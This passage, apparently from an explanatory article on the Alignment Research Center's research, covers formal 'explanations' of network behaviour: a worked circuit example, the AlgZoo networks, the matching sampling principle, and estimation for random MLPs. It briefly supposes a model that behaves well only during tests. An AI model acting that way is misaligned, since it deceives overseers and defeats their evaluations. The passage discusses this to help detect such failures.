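The two halves have the same shape, so every connection in one has a partner in the other. There are 15 such pairs, counting the two inputs to the final gate as a pair. In each of the 8 pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other 7, either both have one or neither does. Any pair could have matched or differed, so it takes 15 bits to record which pairs match.

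The halves therefore start from opposite values, so their correlation is −1. If one of two partner gates in the first layer is AND and the other is OR, their outputs are always opposite, by De Morgan's laws. If both are the same type, their outputs agree half the time, which gives a correlation of 0. Nobody has pointed out a pattern in the gate types yet, so both cases count as equally likely and the average is −0.5. The correlation halves again at each of the next two layers, to −0.25 and then −0.125 at the final gate.

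Two uncorrelated inputs to the final gate would both be false a quarter of the time. With a correlation of −0.125, this falls to 0.25 × (1 − 0.125) = 0.21875. The gate is true in all other cases, so its chance of being true is 0.78125.

Wherever one half has AND, the other has OR. There are 7 pairs of gates, so this takes 7 bits. One half is now exactly the negation of the other, so the whole formula has the form "X OR NOT X", which is always true.

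Only this last account is a proof, since the others give reasons to expect TRUE but don't rule out FALSE. For instance, the circuit (a AND b) OR (NOT a AND NOT b) also ends in OR and has the same pattern of NOT gates, but it is false when a is true and b is false. Changing the second AND to OR gives (a AND b) OR (NOT a OR NOT b), which is always true.

The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the total surprise and removes only 15.08, although the final explanation depends on it. The Center hopes to have a computer find explanations by gradually reducing the total surprise. A program that kept only clear improvements might discard this pattern and never get the total down to 23 bits.

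The Center judges whether a better explanation could exist by comparing the total with how much selection went into producing the behaviour. The person who designed this circuit chose one half at random and made the other by negating it, so there was nothing more to find unless another pattern arose by accident. For a network that has memorised facts, a plain list of those facts is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

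### Where explanation gave out in AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, mostly weights. The Center has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time, update a few neurons after each number, and then give the position of the second-largest. It judged its own explanations of three of them:

| parameters | numbers in the list | accuracy | how far explained |
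|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | fully |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less fully |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | in part |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The 10-parameter network compares a₀x₀ with a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers and the multipliers a₀ and a₁ depend on the region that the inputs fall in. In regions where the two numbers can be equal, the network is always right only if the multipliers are equal too. The multipliers differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network errs only when the numbers are almost equal. The Center used this difference to calculate an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Measuring the rate this precisely by running the network would take tens of thousands of runs.

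The explanation's total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing multipliers in regions where they may differ, and 22 for the two places where they nearly match. The Center considers the network fully understood because training plausibly needed about 40 bits of selection to find such a network. The Center also built a perfect version of the network by hand, with every weight set to 1 or −1.

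Checking every region doesn't work for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, the Center used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate was about as efficient as running the network on random inputs.

In the 432-parameter network, the Center could explain what 5 of the 16 neurons compute. One computes the largest of the numbers before the latest, and another computes how much the latest number raises that maximum. The other three compute how far the latest number falls below the largest so far, though two of them each leave out one earlier number. Leaving out a number is useful because if the maximum drops without it, that number was the largest. The Center used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

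The explanation covers only five neurons. Most of the other 11 have many more strong connections, and few of the trained network's neurons match those of the hand-built one. The descriptions are approximate, and they are less accurate for the more complicated neurons. Five clear descriptions taken from the weights would be a good result by the standards of most research on neurons, but they don't explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 60% or 99%.

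### Competing with random sampling

The simplest way to estimate a model's average output is to run it on random inputs and take the average. This method, called sampling, requires no understanding of the model, so it is a useful baseline. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that every model has an explanation, roughly no larger than the model, that lets an algorithm estimate the model's average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same computing time. The explanation must work for many randomly chosen questions about the model, so that it can't simply state the answer.

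The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", meaning it works from the model's structure without extrapolating from tested inputs to untested ones. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the model outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimate would change only for those 100 inputs and stay close to 0 until someone finds a reason for the pattern. The Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical claim.

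The main purpose is to estimate the chance of rare failures. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a case. Someone who knows that the disaster is an AND of these conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

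Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved the goal for one class of untrained networks. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) consists only of layers of neurons like those described at the start. Given an MLP with random weights, their algorithm estimates its average output over random inputs without running it:

1. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs, including their means and how they vary together.
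2. At each layer, it calculates how the weights change these statistics.
3. It then approximates the effect of the neurons' activation function. If a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for example, its average output after ReLU is about 0.40.
4. At the last layer, it reads off the mean.

To be more accurate, the algorithm also tracks statistics on how the activations differ from a bell curve. To reach an error of about ε in a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and sufficiently small errors.

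The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports tests on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The algorithm beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the operations. Its advantage grew for rarer events. Its estimates were sometimes within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times too rare for sampling to measure with the same amount of computation. However, it often took longer to run because nobody had optimised it for the hardware, and it works less well with additional layers.

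These networks have random weights, so they have no learned structure to explain, and the algorithm needs no explanation beyond the weights. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone can find explanations for trained networks. Training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the algorithm would need "advice" about which ones to track. The Center hopes to update this advice after every training step. In 2025 it reported substantial progress, but no full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained.

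The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account from 2026, reports that the researchers don't fully understand any non-trivial case in which an estimator needs advice about structure. Its author would consider continued failure "a huge red flag". AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Center to improve estimates for random networks, calls the problem for trained networks "remarkably hard".

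A better estimate doesn't always require better understanding. One entry in that contest, skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), reports a score 4.2 times better than the sampling reference. The method runs every network on the same carefully chosen inputs, so it doesn't depend on what is inside any particular network.

### Does anyone need to be able to read the explanation?

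The Alignment Research Center intends its explanations for algorithms to use, and doesn't expect people to understand them. An explanation could be as large as the model and just as unreadable. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues that this makes explanations easier to find than if a person had to be able to follow them. With a formal measure of quality, a computer could search for the explanation while the model trains, adding to it a little at every step. If the explanation is no larger than the model, finding it might take no more computing power than the training does.

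Explaining a model during training could also succeed where explaining the finished model would fail. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless, but the Center could still record each piece of structure as training creates it.

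Critics doubt that any search will find such explanations. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and nothing inside the model explains why. An explanation has to take facts like this as given. But if it also takes as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it can't expose a model that behaves well only during tests. Critics see no clear way to decide which behaviours an explanation may take as given. They also worry that the search could waste effort explaining things the model never learned. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both.

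The Center replies to the first objection by separating the data from the model. It would learn facts about the data from examples, because nobody has optimised the world to mislead an observer, whereas training may have optimised the model to look good. This division seems sensible, but the Center says it has spent very little time on the details.

How much computation the search needs is also uncertain. In the Game of Life, where simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, the rules fit in about 200 bits, but explaining a regularity may require describing a pattern of 250 cells. An explanation can therefore be larger than the system it explains. The Center answers that such patterns matter only if they appear often, and that a search could then find them about as quickly as they arise. It considers this plausible but unproven, and has said that its plan is most likely to fail at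 finding explanations.

Other researchers want explanations that people can use, and an estimate alone often isn't enough. If an estimator gives a 4% error rate for an image classifier on fish, an engineer still won't know that the classifier relies on the fishermen's fingers in the photos. A rejected loan applicant needs a reason, and an unreadable file as large as the model doesn't provide one. A person who can read an explanation may also notice a problem nobody thought to ask about, whereas an estimator only produces estimates of the quantities people ask for.

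The Center mainly wants to use its explanations to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and then to train the model to lower that estimate. This doesn't require anyone to read the explanations, but people would still have to define "catastrophe" precisely enough for an algorithm to use. *A Mike's-Eye View* describes the question of what to align a model to as the most neglected part of the plan.
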